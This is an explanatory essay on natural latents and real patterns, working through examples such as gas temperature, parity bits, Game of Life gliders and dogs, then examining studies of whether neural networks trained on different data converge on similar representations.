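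For redundancy, we estimate the temperature $T$ from one chunk of $N$ molecules. Each molecule has three velocity components, and each component has an average kinetic energy of $\tfrac{1}{2}kT$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Divided by $\tfrac{1}{2}kT$, the chunk's total kinetic energy has a mean of $3N$ and a variance of $6N$. The relative error of the estimate is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{6N}}{3N} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{3N}}.$$

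Rounded to the nearest kelvin, the temperature has about 6.6 bits of entropy. The last column shows how many of those bits someone still lacks after seeing one chunk.

| Molecules in the chunk | Relative error | Error at 300 K | Missing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 24 K | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 2.4 K | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 0.08% | 0.24 K | 0.64 |
| 100 million | 0.008% | 0.024 K | 0.06 |

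A million molecules of ordinary air would fill a cube about a third of a micrometre wide, so the chunks can be very small, but not arbitrarily small. Estimating the temperature from a single molecule gives a relative error of 82%, so if each molecule is its own observable, temperature still satisfies mediation but fails redundancy badly.

As with the exact bias of the coin, a second chunk always adds about half a bit of information about the exact temperature. This matters less as the chunks grow, because larger chunks share more information. Two chunks of $10^{22}$ molecules share about 33 bits.

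If we don't know the density either, we can estimate it by counting the molecules in a chunk, and the natural latent is then temperature and density together.

### The gas as a real pattern

Temperature also meets the compression criterion. Suppose we record each velocity component of a million argon atoms to the nearest metre per second. A bit map that allows for speeds up to 2,048 metres per second in either direction needs 12 bits per component. At 300 kelvin, a code based on the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution needs about 10, which saves about 6 million of the 36 million bits. A code designed for 330 kelvin instead would waste about 9,500 bits, while stating the temperature accurately enough to avoid most of that waste takes only a dozen or so.

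However, compression doesn't require separate chunks to carry the same information. If an insulating wall divides the box into halves with unrelated temperatures, each temperature compresses the record of its own half. Both temperatures are real patterns, but the only natural latent over the two halves is a constant.

The philosopher of physics Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, uses a similar box to explain how the objects of one physical theory emerge from those of another. The box holds a fluid of about $10^{24}$ atoms. Describing every atom's position and velocity takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ numbers. Describing the fluid takes a few smooth functions for quantities such as density and temperature, which evolve by the Navier–Stokes equation. The atomic theory has no concept of a fluid, which raises the question of whether there is really a fluid in the box.

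Wallace argues that the fluid is a pattern in the atoms, and that it is real because theories that include it explain and predict so much. He rejects the view that the two theories are simply about different things, because physicists can derive much of the fluid theory from the atomic one. He also does not think the fluid is just the sum of the atoms, because in the clearest derivations he knows, it corresponds to a collection of the slowest-varying waves in their distribution. He adds that if we call the fluid a convenient fiction, we must say the same of atoms, which emerge from something deeper.

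One objection is that this makes reality depend on what is useful to us. Wallace replies that, given some assumptions about the atoms' dynamics and initial state, it is a mathematical fact that a small part of the information about them approximately follows an equation of its own. Usefulness matters only when we choose which objects to talk about in putting the mathematics into words.

Wallace cares whether the fluid's present state is enough to predict its future state, which is different from redundancy. We can't work out the density in one corner of the box from the opposite corner while a sound wave is passing through, so the full density pattern isn't a natural latent over large chunks. But Wallace's account also includes the law that relates the high-level variables. As *The Plan* acknowledges, natural latents may identify the variables that belong in such a law, such as pressure,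 volume and temperature, but they reveal little about the law itself. They also don't settle how best to represent those variables.

### Which choices change the answer?

Critics of Wentworth's example object that physicists have to *coarse-grain*, or group many detailed states together, before they can define quantities such as entropy. Boltzmann's entropy depends on the number of molecular states that look the same on a large scale. Positions and velocities are continuous, so there are infinitely many such states, and we have to divide them into cells before we can count them. Classical physics doesn't fix the size of the cells.

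The size of the cells doesn't affect the temperature, though. If we double the volume of the cell for each molecule, the entropy of $N$ molecules falls by $Nk\ln 2$, whatever their energy. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy ($1/T = \partial S/\partial E$), so this constant drops out. The natural-latent argument doesn't need these cells. It does need chunks, but moving or enlarging them only changes how precisely we can estimate the temperature from each one.

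A different kind of division does change the latent. Suppose one observable is the positions of all the molecules and the other is all their velocities. In an ideal gas, the positions are independent of the velocities, so the only natural latent is a constant. The gas hasn't changed, but the temperature is no longer a natural latent. Wentworth could reply that influences in our world travel through space, which makes regions of space a less arbitrary choice.

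The physicist E. T. Jaynes raised a harder problem by arguing that entropy depends on which variables an experimenter controls. Suppose two kinds of argon that no known experiment can tell apart each fill half of a box. An experimenter who removes the partition sees no change and records no increase in entropy. A second experimenter later discovers a substance that dissolves only one kind. For the second experimenter, mixing one mole of atoms in total increases the entropy by $Nk\ln 2$ and loses the chance to extract about 1,700 joules of work at 300 kelvin. Both experimenters are right about how much work they can extract with the means they have.

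The natural latent also depends on what our description records. If we record which kind of argon each atom in each chunk is, and the overall proportions are uncertain, those proportions become part of the natural latent. But the old variables remain, and both experimenters still measure the same temperature.

Temperature also doesn't correspond to any single microscopic quantity. It fixes the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but radiation, which has no molecules, has a temperature too. This isn't much of a problem for the natural-latent criterion, which depends on what the observables share. If a box contains both gas and radiation in equilibrium, measuring either one gives the temperature of the other.

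Chaos can't explain everything either, because the laws of motion work equally well backwards. If we calculate the past from what we know of the present, collisions amplify our uncertainty just as quickly. We would conclude that the gas was probably spread evenly a minute ago, even if someone had only just released it from a bottle. To avoid this conclusion, we need an assumption about the past. The philosopher David Albert defends one called the *Past Hypothesis*, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Wallace agrees that derivations of fluid behaviour generally require a time-asymmetric assumption somewhere.

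Dekkers and Landsman, in *Irreversibility and randomness*, trace irreversibility to the algorithmic randomness of the molecules' paths, a property that isn't symmetric under time reversal, although they define this randomness relative to a probability measure. For Boltzmann's dilute gas, the measure makes the particles independent at the start, so not all the probabilities come from the physics. But once we accept the equilibrium distribution, the check on the two chunks doesn't depend on the direction of time.

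### Near the critical point

Another objection is that a concept that works at one scale may have no exact counterpart at another. Physicists often derive one theory from another by letting some quantity become zero or infinite, and the philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that many of these limits are *singular*, meaning that what happens at the limit differs in kind from what happens nearby. For example, a perfectly sharp phase transition requires infinitely many molecules. The objection doesn't apply to the temperature of an ordinary gas, since we worked out the errors for finite chunks. It is more of a problem for the suggestion in *The Telephone Theorem* that all natural abstractions fit into one "global ontology".

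At the critical point of a fluid, the difference between liquid and gas disappears. For carbon dioxide, this happens at about 31 °C and 73 atmospheres. One degree above that temperature, at the critical density, fluctuations in density are correlated over several nanometres. A thousandth of a degree above it, they are correlated over several hundred, and the fluid turns milky because the fluctuations scatter light.

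We can still estimate the temperature from each chunk as well as before, because the molecules' velocities follow the same distribution. But mediation fails for nearby chunks, because they share information about the fluctuations that the temperature doesn't explain. Using larger chunks that are further apart solves this problem except at the critical point, where the fluctuations extend across the whole container. We could then add the large-scale density pattern to the latent, but we couldn't infer the whole pattern from any single chunk, so redundancy would fail instead. The pattern may still be useful for compression.

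### An observer who knows every molecule

Suppose an observer knows the exact state of every molecule. Nothing in the box is uncertain for her, so every variable has zero entropy and the only natural latent is a constant. The translation theorem doesn't apply, because her predictions differ from ours. Wentworth and Lorell, in a comment on their paper, suggest the version with programs as a partial way around such differences.

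On AXRP, Filan asked Wentworth why anyone in a deterministic world should be uncertain at all. Wentworth answered that an observer is part of the world, and that the atoms in a person's body can't encode both their own state and the state of everything else. He added that rulers and eyes have limited precision. The first answer rules out an observer who knows the state of the whole universe, but not one who knows the state of one small box, so for the box the argument depends on the limits of measurement.

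The version with programs gives a better result here, because knowing the chunks' records exactly doesn't make the temperature trivial. The temperature still helps describe each chunk briefly, and in an ordinary gas the chunks have little else in common.

The natural latent of a *simulated* gas could be the program that runs the simulation. Suppose a computer places the molecules in a simple arrangement and then applies exact laws of motion for a long time. The shortest description of any large chunk might be the program for the whole simulation, followed by the chunk's location. The temperature would then leave out most of what the chunks share. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could find the program, but the molecules would look random to the rest of us, and we would measure a temperature.

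The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* similarly attributes the apparent randomness of real gases to observers' limited computing power, and suggests that other observers might see things differently. Wentworth's argument relies on limited information instead. This seems the stronger reason for a real box of gas, because quantum uncertainty and outside disturbances keep adding bits that no amount of computing could recover from an earlier measurement.

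## Gliders and dogs, patterns that no single part reveals

Temperature meets the natural-latent criterion because any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it. Other patterns depend on how the parts fit together, so no single part reveals them. These patterns can shorten a description as easily as any others, but the redundancy requirement seems to rule them out.

### Two coins and their parity

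Two fair coin tosses give two bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A third bit, the *parity* $X_3$, is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Each of the three bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so listing them one by one takes 3 bits. But any two of them determine the third, so 2 bits are enough. The parity rule is a clear example of a real pattern, since it shortens a record of a thousand rounds from 3,000 bits to 2,000 and lets anyone who has seen two bits of a new round predict the third with certainty.

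However, no two of the bits share any information. If a latent satisfied redundancy, we could read it off both $X_1$ and $X_2$. These are independent, so the latent would have to be constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the first two bits determine the third. The three bits therefore have no natural latent. Allowing small errors hardly helps. If each bit determines a latent to within 0.1 bits, the latent's entropy is at most 0.2 bits, which leaves at least 0.8 of the 1 shared bit unexplained.

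Mediation is also very demanding here, because any latent that makes the three bits independent has to determine all of them. Given such a latent, $X_3$ is independent of the other two bits but also a function of them, so it can have only one possible value. The same argument applies to $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Natural latents appear as soon as we group two of the bits together. If the first two bits form one observable and the third forms the other, $X_3$ is an exact natural latent. We can work it out from the pair or read it directly, and once we know it, the two observables have nothing else in common. The other groupings work the same way:

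| Observables | Natural latent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ separately | none | – |
| $(X_1, X_2)$ and $X_3$ | $X_3$ | 1 bit |
| $(X_1, X_3)$ and $X_2$ | $X_2$ | 1 bit |
| $(X_2, X_3)$ and $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 1 bit |

Suppose Alice uses one of these groupings and Bob uses another. They make the same predictions and each has an exact natural latent, but Alice's latent gives no information about Bob's. This doesn't violate the translation theorem, which assumes that they share a pair of observables. But the probabilities give no reason to prefer one grouping, because they don't show which bit we computed from the other two. The three groupings are equally good and lead to three unrelated concepts, whereas in the lamp example a bad grouping only hid the switch.

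The compression criterion does better, because the three bits take 2 bits to describe however we group them. It doesn't determine which bit to drop, but Alice and Bob can translate each other's whole record whichever two bits each keeps. The criterion depends on the choice of data, since someone who records only two of the bits finds no pattern.

### A glider in the Game of Life

Dennett's main example of a real pattern comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. Under Life's single rule, a cell with exactly three live neighbours is live at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and all other cells are dead.

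A *glider* is a group of five live cells that changes shape for three steps and on the fourth regains its original shape, one square further along a diagonal. Dennett points out that nothing moves at the level of cells, which stay in place and switch on or off. At the level of gliders, one object travels across the grid, and another kind of object, an "eater", can consume it in four steps. After twelve steps the glider covers none of the squares it started on, and Ladyman describes such objects as persisting "only structurally".

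Dennett counts gliders as real because they make description and prediction much more efficient. Suppose a grid of 100 by 100 cells has edges that wrap around and contains only a single glider. A bit map of the grid takes 10,000 bits, while a list of the glider's five live cells takes about 60. A glider has four possible directions, four stages in its cycle and 10,000 positions, for a total of 160,000 possible states, so specifying its state takes about 17 bits. The concept of a glider therefore saves about 42 bits compared with listing the live cells.

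Using gliders to describe a film of the grid's whole history saves few additional bits, because the first snapshot and the rule already determine everything that follows. The glider mainly saves computation. To find it a hundred steps later, we can shift it 25 squares horizontally and 25 vertically, whereas applying the rule to every cell at each step takes a million updates. A count of bits omits this saving, but Ladyman and Ross's measure includes it because it counts steps of computation.

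The saving comes with a risk, because predictions about a glider can fail if stray live cells break it. Dennett says this kind of prediction works "sketchily and riskily", but he thinks the risk is often well worth taking. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and eaters, on a grid of about $10^{13}$ cells. An observer who recognised it as a chess computer could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

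### Over cells and over time

Life is deterministic, so an observer who knows the starting grid is in the same position as the one who knows every molecule of the gas. To apply the criterion, we need an observer who is uncertain about the grid. Suppose she knows that it contains one glider but considers all 160,000 states equally likely.

If the observables are the individual cells, the glider fails redundancy badly. Every stage of every glider has five live cells, so a given cell is live with probability 5 in 10,000 whichever way the glider is heading. One cell therefore provides no information about the direction, and on average only about 0.006 bits about anything. A constant latent fails mediation, because encoding the cells separately takes about 45 more bits than encoding them together. Like the parity bits, the glider pattern compresses well but isn't a natural latent over the smallest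 parts.

Now suppose the observables are two snapshots of the whole grid, a known number of steps apart. Each snapshot determines the other, so the natural latent is the glider's complete 17-bit state, which includes its exact position and stage as well as its direction.

A natural latent over time is more selective when part of the state persists while the rest gets mixed, as with the shuffled deck. Wentworth and Lorell apply this idea to a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before. The persistent part is then an approximate natural latent between the first and last states.

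In a gas, collisions scramble the particles' positions. Nothing scrambles a lone glider's position, but an observer without a clock can't keep track of it. On our grid, the glider returns to its starting state every 400 steps. If the observer has no idea how many steps separate the two snapshots, the first doesn't help her work out how far along its path the glider is in the second. Both snapshots still show the glider's direction and the diagonal it travels along, which together form an exact natural latent of about 8.6 bits. If the grid might have contained some other object instead, the latent would also include the type of object.

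The latent therefore has 17 bits or 8.6, depending on whether the observer has a clock. Some information is lost to every observer, though, because the rule can turn different grids into the same one. For example, a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step, so the position of a lone cell far from the glider is only in the first snapshot, and the natural latent doesn't include it.

Dennett's risk of stray cells corresponds to the tolerance $\epsilon$. If such cells destroy one glider in a hundred between the snapshots and leave no clue to its course, someone who sees only the later snapshot lacks 1% of the 8.6 bits on average, or about 0.09 bits. The direction and diagonal are still a good approximate natural latent.

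Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science in one important respect. Its patterns appear in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, whereas temperature shows up in many kinds of measurement. We can observe the same glider at many different times, but we can't confirm it with a different kind of instrument.

### A dog and its atoms

Dogs raise the same difficulty as gliders. An atom in a particular state could belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so "this is a dog" is not redundant over atoms. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025), part of a research agenda on how to learn well-structured models of the world, explains why using larger pieces doesn't easily solve this. We can identify a dog from just its head, a paw, its heart or a strand of its DNA, whereas with the parity bits we need all the other bits to work out the last one. But the number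 of atoms we need depends on where they are, since the atoms in one strand of DNA are enough but the same number scattered through the body are not.

One suggestion is to take the dog's states over time as the observables. Every frame of a detailed three-dimensional film of the dog shows a dog, just as every snapshot of the grid shows a glider. But this seems to leave out too much, because a dog also seems to be an abstraction over its atoms at a single moment.

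*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* instead takes a dog's features, such as its DNA, skull shape and the sound of its bark, as observables. These features predict one another only if we assume we are looking at an ordinary animal, since a dog's head might otherwise belong to a statue. Similarly, the parity bits $X_1$ and $X_2$ are unrelated until we learn $X_3$, after which each determines the other.

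But a skull or a strand of DNA is itself an arrangement of atoms, so the same problem recurs one level down. The essay proposes a general procedure. For every set of variables, we compute the information that the whole set carries but no smaller set does, which information theorists call *synergy*. We then add these results to the original variables and look for redundancy among all of them. The essay acknowledges that there are far too many sets to check, and that adding synergy as a separate variable makes the description longer, which works against compression. For example, two coin tosses take 3 bits instead of 2 when their parity is added as a third variable.

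Even if we choose body parts as the observables, "dog" is probably not the natural latent. A dog's head and paw contain the same genome, and both reflect the dog's age and size. The latent has to include all of this, or mediation fails. "Dog" is a function of the latent, but so are "mammal" and "old dog". To get a concept of dogs in general, we need to divide the observables differently, such as into two large random groups of dogs. The groups have to be large because a single dog may be atypical, for example by having three legs.

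### Leaving out one part

Wentworth accepted that requiring every atom to reveal the dog was too strict for everyday concepts. An earlier version of the theory by Wentworth and Lorell had used a looser condition, *weak redundancy*, under which we must be able to recover the latent from all the observables but one, whichever one is missing. If $X_{-i}$ stands for every observable except $X_i$, this means that

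$$H(\Lambda \mid X_{-i}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The majority among Carol's 1,000 coin flips nearly satisfies this condition, but the exact number of heads does not, because we can't complete the count without the last flip.

Alice's guarantee still holds after this change. Suppose her latent satisfies weak redundancy exactly. Given any value of the latent Bob uses to explain them, the observables are independent, so every combination of their individually possible values can occur. We can get from any combination to any other by changing one observable at a time. No single change can alter Alice's latent, because the remaining observables are enough to determine it. Her latent therefore has only one possible value once we know Bob's. As before, the approximate bound gets worse with more observables, which matters a great deal for atoms.

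The parity bits pass this test. Any two of them determine the third, so we can recover the complete record when any one bit is missing. The record also satisfies mediation, so it is an exact weak natural latent over the three separate bits. Its entropy is 2 bits, exactly the length of the best compressed description.

The glider also satisfies weak redundancy. A glider always has five live cells, so if one of the 10,000 cells is hidden, it must be live if we can see four live cells and dead if we can see five. The glider's complete state is therefore an exact weak natural latent over the cells. Redundancy ruled out both patterns, but weak redundancy allows them without any grouping.

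But in both cases the latent is a complete record of the data, whereas an abstraction is supposed to leave things out. Anyone who explains every bit or every cell must already have that record in some form, so Alice's guarantee doesn't tell her much about how Bob thinks. The choice of grouping also matters under weak redundancy. With only two observables, weak redundancy is the same condition as ordinary redundancy, so the three ways of pairing the parity bits still give three unrelated latents.

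Wentworth thinks weak redundancy is too loose for dogs, since a dog can lose far more than one atom and still be recognisable. He would prefer an intermediate condition, such as that we can recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. He hoped this would guarantee a convenient form of mediation, with an error that shrinks as the sample gets smaller.

The obstacle is again a construction similar to parity. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* mentions Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, which can split a number into a million shares so that any 20,000 of them reveal it but any 19,999 reveal nothing about it. The simplest version hides the number as the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each share is another point on the line, so two shares determine the line, while one share leaves every height equally likely. Curves with more coefficients require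 more shares.

A secret like this satisfies the 2% condition, but smaller groups of shares contain no information about it. Wentworth thinks such codes need enormous individual variables, so a reasonable limit on variable size might rule them out. But the shares in Shamir's scheme can be quite small. With a million shares, 20 bits each is enough, and the size of each share grows only with the logarithm of the number of shares. A fixed limit would rule the scheme out for a large enough system, but it would have to be fairly tight.

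A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* suggests listing the sets of atoms that are each enough to identify a dog. Ordinary redundancy requires every atom to be enough by itself, while weak redundancy requires the remaining atoms to be enough when any one is missing. A dog's list might include the head, each paw and each strand of DNA. The possible lists form a *redundancy lattice*, in which some lists are more demanding than others. A concept does well if many small sets are each enough to identify it.

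This is more flexible, and it keeps Alice's guarantee as long as no atom belongs to every set on the list. We can then leave out any atom and still have a set that is enough, so weak redundancy holds. With the lattice, we also don't need to choose a grouping for the parity bits. The list for $X_1$ contains $X_1$ itself and the pair $(X_2, X_3)$, and the other two bits have similar lists. If Alice and Bob both collect every such concept, they get the same three bits, but they store 3 bits of concepts for 2 bits of data, the same overcounting as before.

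### A glider and a distant block

Unlike redundancy, which excludes too much, the basic compression criterion is too permissive. Suppose we add a *block*, a square of four live cells that never changes, to the grid well away from the glider's path. We can treat the glider and the block as a single object, a "glider-block". Saying where both parts are takes about 31 bits, compared with 10,000 for the bit map, and we can predict that the glider will move while the block stays still. The glider-block is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's definition, even though its two parts don't seem to form a single object.

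Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, calls this sort of objection the problem of "philosophically perverse patterns". She replies that it rests on a mistake about what a definition of patterns is for, and that a bare definition shouldn't rule particular examples in or out. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but a test for objective concepts still needs some way to separate the glider from the glider-block.

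Indispensability provides one. If the glider and the block are both on our list of patterns, the glider-block adds nothing, because the two separate descriptions also take 31 bits and give the same predictions. The formal test of Suñé and Martínez compares a pattern with only one simpler pattern at a time, so it needs a small change to give this result. The glider alone can't replace the glider-block, because we would still need about 13 bits to place the block. The test works if we let several simpler patterns together replace a complicated one.

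Mediation doesn't exclude compounds, because it only requires a latent to contain enough information. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, the temperature and pressure of a gas, combined with the result of an unrelated die roll, still mediate between two chunks of the gas. Redundancy excludes the die roll because neither chunk reveals it. Redundancy also excludes the glider-block if the observables are two regions of the grid, one with the glider and one with the block, because neither region reveals where the other object is.

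With snapshots over time, the natural-latent criterion requires the compound of glider and block. Suppose again that the observer has no clock. Both snapshots show the glider's course and the block's position, and neither determines the other. A latent that included only the glider would fail mediation, because the snapshots would still share about 13 bits about the block. The natural latent contains both, about 22 bits in total. To get the glider alone, we would have to crop the block out of the snapshots.

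We can also separate the two by comparing many cases. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* considers a concept of "dog" that includes whatever is nearby. Some dogs would then come with rocks and others with grass, and no single latent would fit them all, so the concept keeps only the dog. Similarly, if we see many gliders and only a few have a block nearby, the block isn't part of what they have in common. If every glider came with a block at the same distance and direction, both criteria would accept the glider-block, because stating one position would be enough to place both objects, and the glider's region would reveal where the block was.

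This comparison works only after someone has divided the world into pieces that each contain one dog or one glider. A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post lists this as one of the theory's limitations and notes that it isn't clear how to pick the observables out of a general stream of data.

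## Neural networks trained on different data

The examples so far specified their observables. Real AI systems learn from photographs, text and scientific records that nobody has divided into observables, yet many seem to end up with similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as evidence that convergence is the default. To tell whether it supports their criterion, the compression criterion or neither, we need to work out what each predicts.

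### Two sets of predictions

Dennett's definition covers which patterns exist but not which ones a learner will find. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, fills this gap for human brains. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and adjusts its internal model to reduce the errors. This amounts to looking for the model $M$ of the data $D$ with the smallest total description length,

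$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where the first term is the number of bits needed to state the model and the second is the number needed to correct its errors. Under an optimal code, the model with the shortest total description is also the most probable one given the data.

He illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit per error and ignoring the cost of the instruction to repeat. Repeating 01 takes 2 bits and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. Repeating 01101111 takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying the whole string takes 16 bits. The second model has the lowest total of the three, but a learner that could also consider repeating 01101110 would get the total down to 8.

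So we should expect two learners to agree if they have the same data, consider the same models, find the same ones simple (a preference called an *inductive bias* in machine learning) and have enough capacity to find the best one. Even then, several models can tie for best, as with the many optimal codes for the three-word runs. Gładziejewski accepts that there are usually several efficient ways to compress a signal, and that the choice depends on the learner's goals, its limits and the architecture of its internal model.

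He also explains why we perceive cats rather than objects made of a cat's whiskers, a pizza crust and the dust on a cupboard. The movement of a cat's paws helps us predict the movement of its torso and tail, so the concept of a cat lets us describe them much more briefly. Observing the whiskers, the crust or the dust helps us predict almost nothing about the other two. Wentworth and Lorell could accept this explanation, because it relies on several parts of the cat carrying the same information.

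Their own criterion picks out concepts recoverable from many separate observations. By the translation theorem, a system has enough information to compute such a concept if its latents account for everything those observations share. Its latents need not capture details that appear in only one observation.

| | Compression | Natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that should recur | Those that shorten the description of both systems' data | Those recoverable from each of several separate observations |
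| What the systems must share | Data, inductive bias and capacity | Predictions, and a way of dividing the observations |
| What may differ | The choice between equally good rivals | Details of single observations, and how each system stores the shared concept |

### Why would a network use natural latents?

The translation theorem doesn't show that a network will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive arguments that many systems will, one from limited bandwidth and one from robustness to lost inputs, but neither is a proof. We can try out both arguments on the three-word runs.

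Suppose one part of a network reads the first word of a run and passes a message to another part, which predicts the second word. If the message can be only 1 bit long, the best message is the topic, which conveys everything the first word reveals about the second. A 1-bit message about whether the word comes first alphabetically within its topic would be useless for the prediction. But if the message can be 2 bits long, the network can pass on the whole word and doesn't have to isolate the topic.

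The bandwidth argument therefore works only if the channel is about as narrow as the latent and a natural latent exists. With the badly wired lamps, a network that predicts the right lamp from the left would send the left lamp's state, while one that predicts the left lamp from the right would send the right lamp's state. These messages differ on one evening in ten.

If any two of the three words might be missing, the topic is the only information always available to a network. Robustness is therefore a reason to keep track of the topic, but only the bandwidth argument gives a reason to discard everything else. Even together, the two arguments don't show that a network will store the topic as a separate piece that someone could find.

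### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data, different objectives and even different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

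The numbers in two networks' representations aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. For a set of photographs with captions, we can list each photograph's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and each caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists.

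Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that two models shared an average of 1.6 out of ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

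"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three possible reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. These reasons concern data and tasks, network capacity, and inductive bias, so they fit the compression account closely, and none of them involves redundancy.

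They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying events. The proof concerns *contrastive* learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from unrelated ones. Up to a constant, such a learner's measure of similarity between two observations $a$ and $b$ approaches their *pointwise mutual information*,

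$$\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which is the number of bits we save in describing $b$ if we already know $a$.

In the three-word runs, *cat* and *dog* have the same pointwise mutual information with every word, so a contrastive learner doesn't distinguish them and keeps only the topic, which is the natural latent. (The runs need a little added noise to keep the formula finite.) But the pointwise mutual information is also well defined for the badly wired lamps, which have no good natural latent. It is about 0.85 bits when the lamps match and −2.3 when they don't, and two contrastive learners would also converge on these values. So convergence doesn't require a natural latent, at least for learners with the same objective and data with the same statistics.

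### Similar information, different neighbours

Neighbour lists are also an imperfect test of the translation theorem. We can translate perfectly between the two 4-bit codes for the three-word runs, one with a topic bit and one that records differences, but they give different neighbour lists. In each code, a run's nearest neighbours are the four runs whose codewords differ from its own in one digit. Three of these neighbours share the run's topic in the first code, but none do in the second, where changing any one digit changes the topic. Only one of the four neighbours is the same in both codes, which gives a score of 0.25, slightly below the 0.27 we would expect by chance.

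Two networks can therefore have exactly the same information and still get a low score. A high score means that the networks arrange their information in similar ways, which the theorem does not guarantee.

An older method comes closer to testing translation. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map. The combined network performed well even when the two networks had been trained on different image collections, ImageNet and Places-365. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

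### Correcting for size and chance

Similarity scores can rise with a network's size for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). By many measures, networks that represent each input with more numbers look more alike by chance, especially when there are few test inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by luck.

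To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and repeated the whole search for the best match. After many shuffles, they found the score $c$ that about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If the real score is $s$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c},$$

or zero if $s$ is below $c$.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure, compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for the overlap between neighbour lists stayed at about 0.85. The team concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

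*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while centred kernel alignment is global and uses numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it connects all 1,024 inputs using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length, then counts how many links two networks share. This overlap remained statistically significant for all 204 pairs after the correction, and rose with the models' capacity much as the neighbour scores did.

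Next they weighted each shared neighbour or link by $e^{-|\log r|/\tau}$, where $r$ is the ratio of the two networks' distances after rescaling. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. The neighbour score kept 86% of its value at $\tau = 1$, 39% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 6% at $\tau = 0.01$. The tendency of more capable models to agree more also faded.

The last figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because at $\tau = 0.01$ a difference of just 1% in the distances removes 63% of the weight. All three figures are roughly what we would see if the distances differed by 17% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. So the distances are roughly similar across the networks, though this might mean little if most neighbours are about equally far away.

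### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

All of these tests used the same small set of pictures and captions. If the query is a picture of a car and the set contains only one other, that picture may be the nearest neighbour in both models because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections.

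When the search covered 15 million image-caption pairs, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours of a typical vision model and those of a typical language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a car, the vision model might now find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, fell far less in the same test.

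The overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew when each neighbour list contained the closest 1% of items. Identifying the closest 1% takes about 7 bits of information per neighbour, while picking out the ten closest among 15 million takes over 20. The models therefore share some coarse structure but very little fine structure. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about the closest 1%, so the earlier studies by Gröger and colleagues and by You and colleagues did not test fine structure.

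Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the upward trend has continued, using 55 language models, including recent ones. They found that agreement with vision models levelled off as the language models improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction and common-sense sentence completion, as Huh and colleagues had.

The fine structure may be missing because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increase agreement. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words. One of their measures compares how two models rank the distances between all pairs of images. On this measure, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51–58% as well as two vision models did. Language models still agreed closely with one another about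 the fine differences between images of the same kind of object. Each kind of model seems to represent fine detail consistently, but the two kinds arrange it differently.

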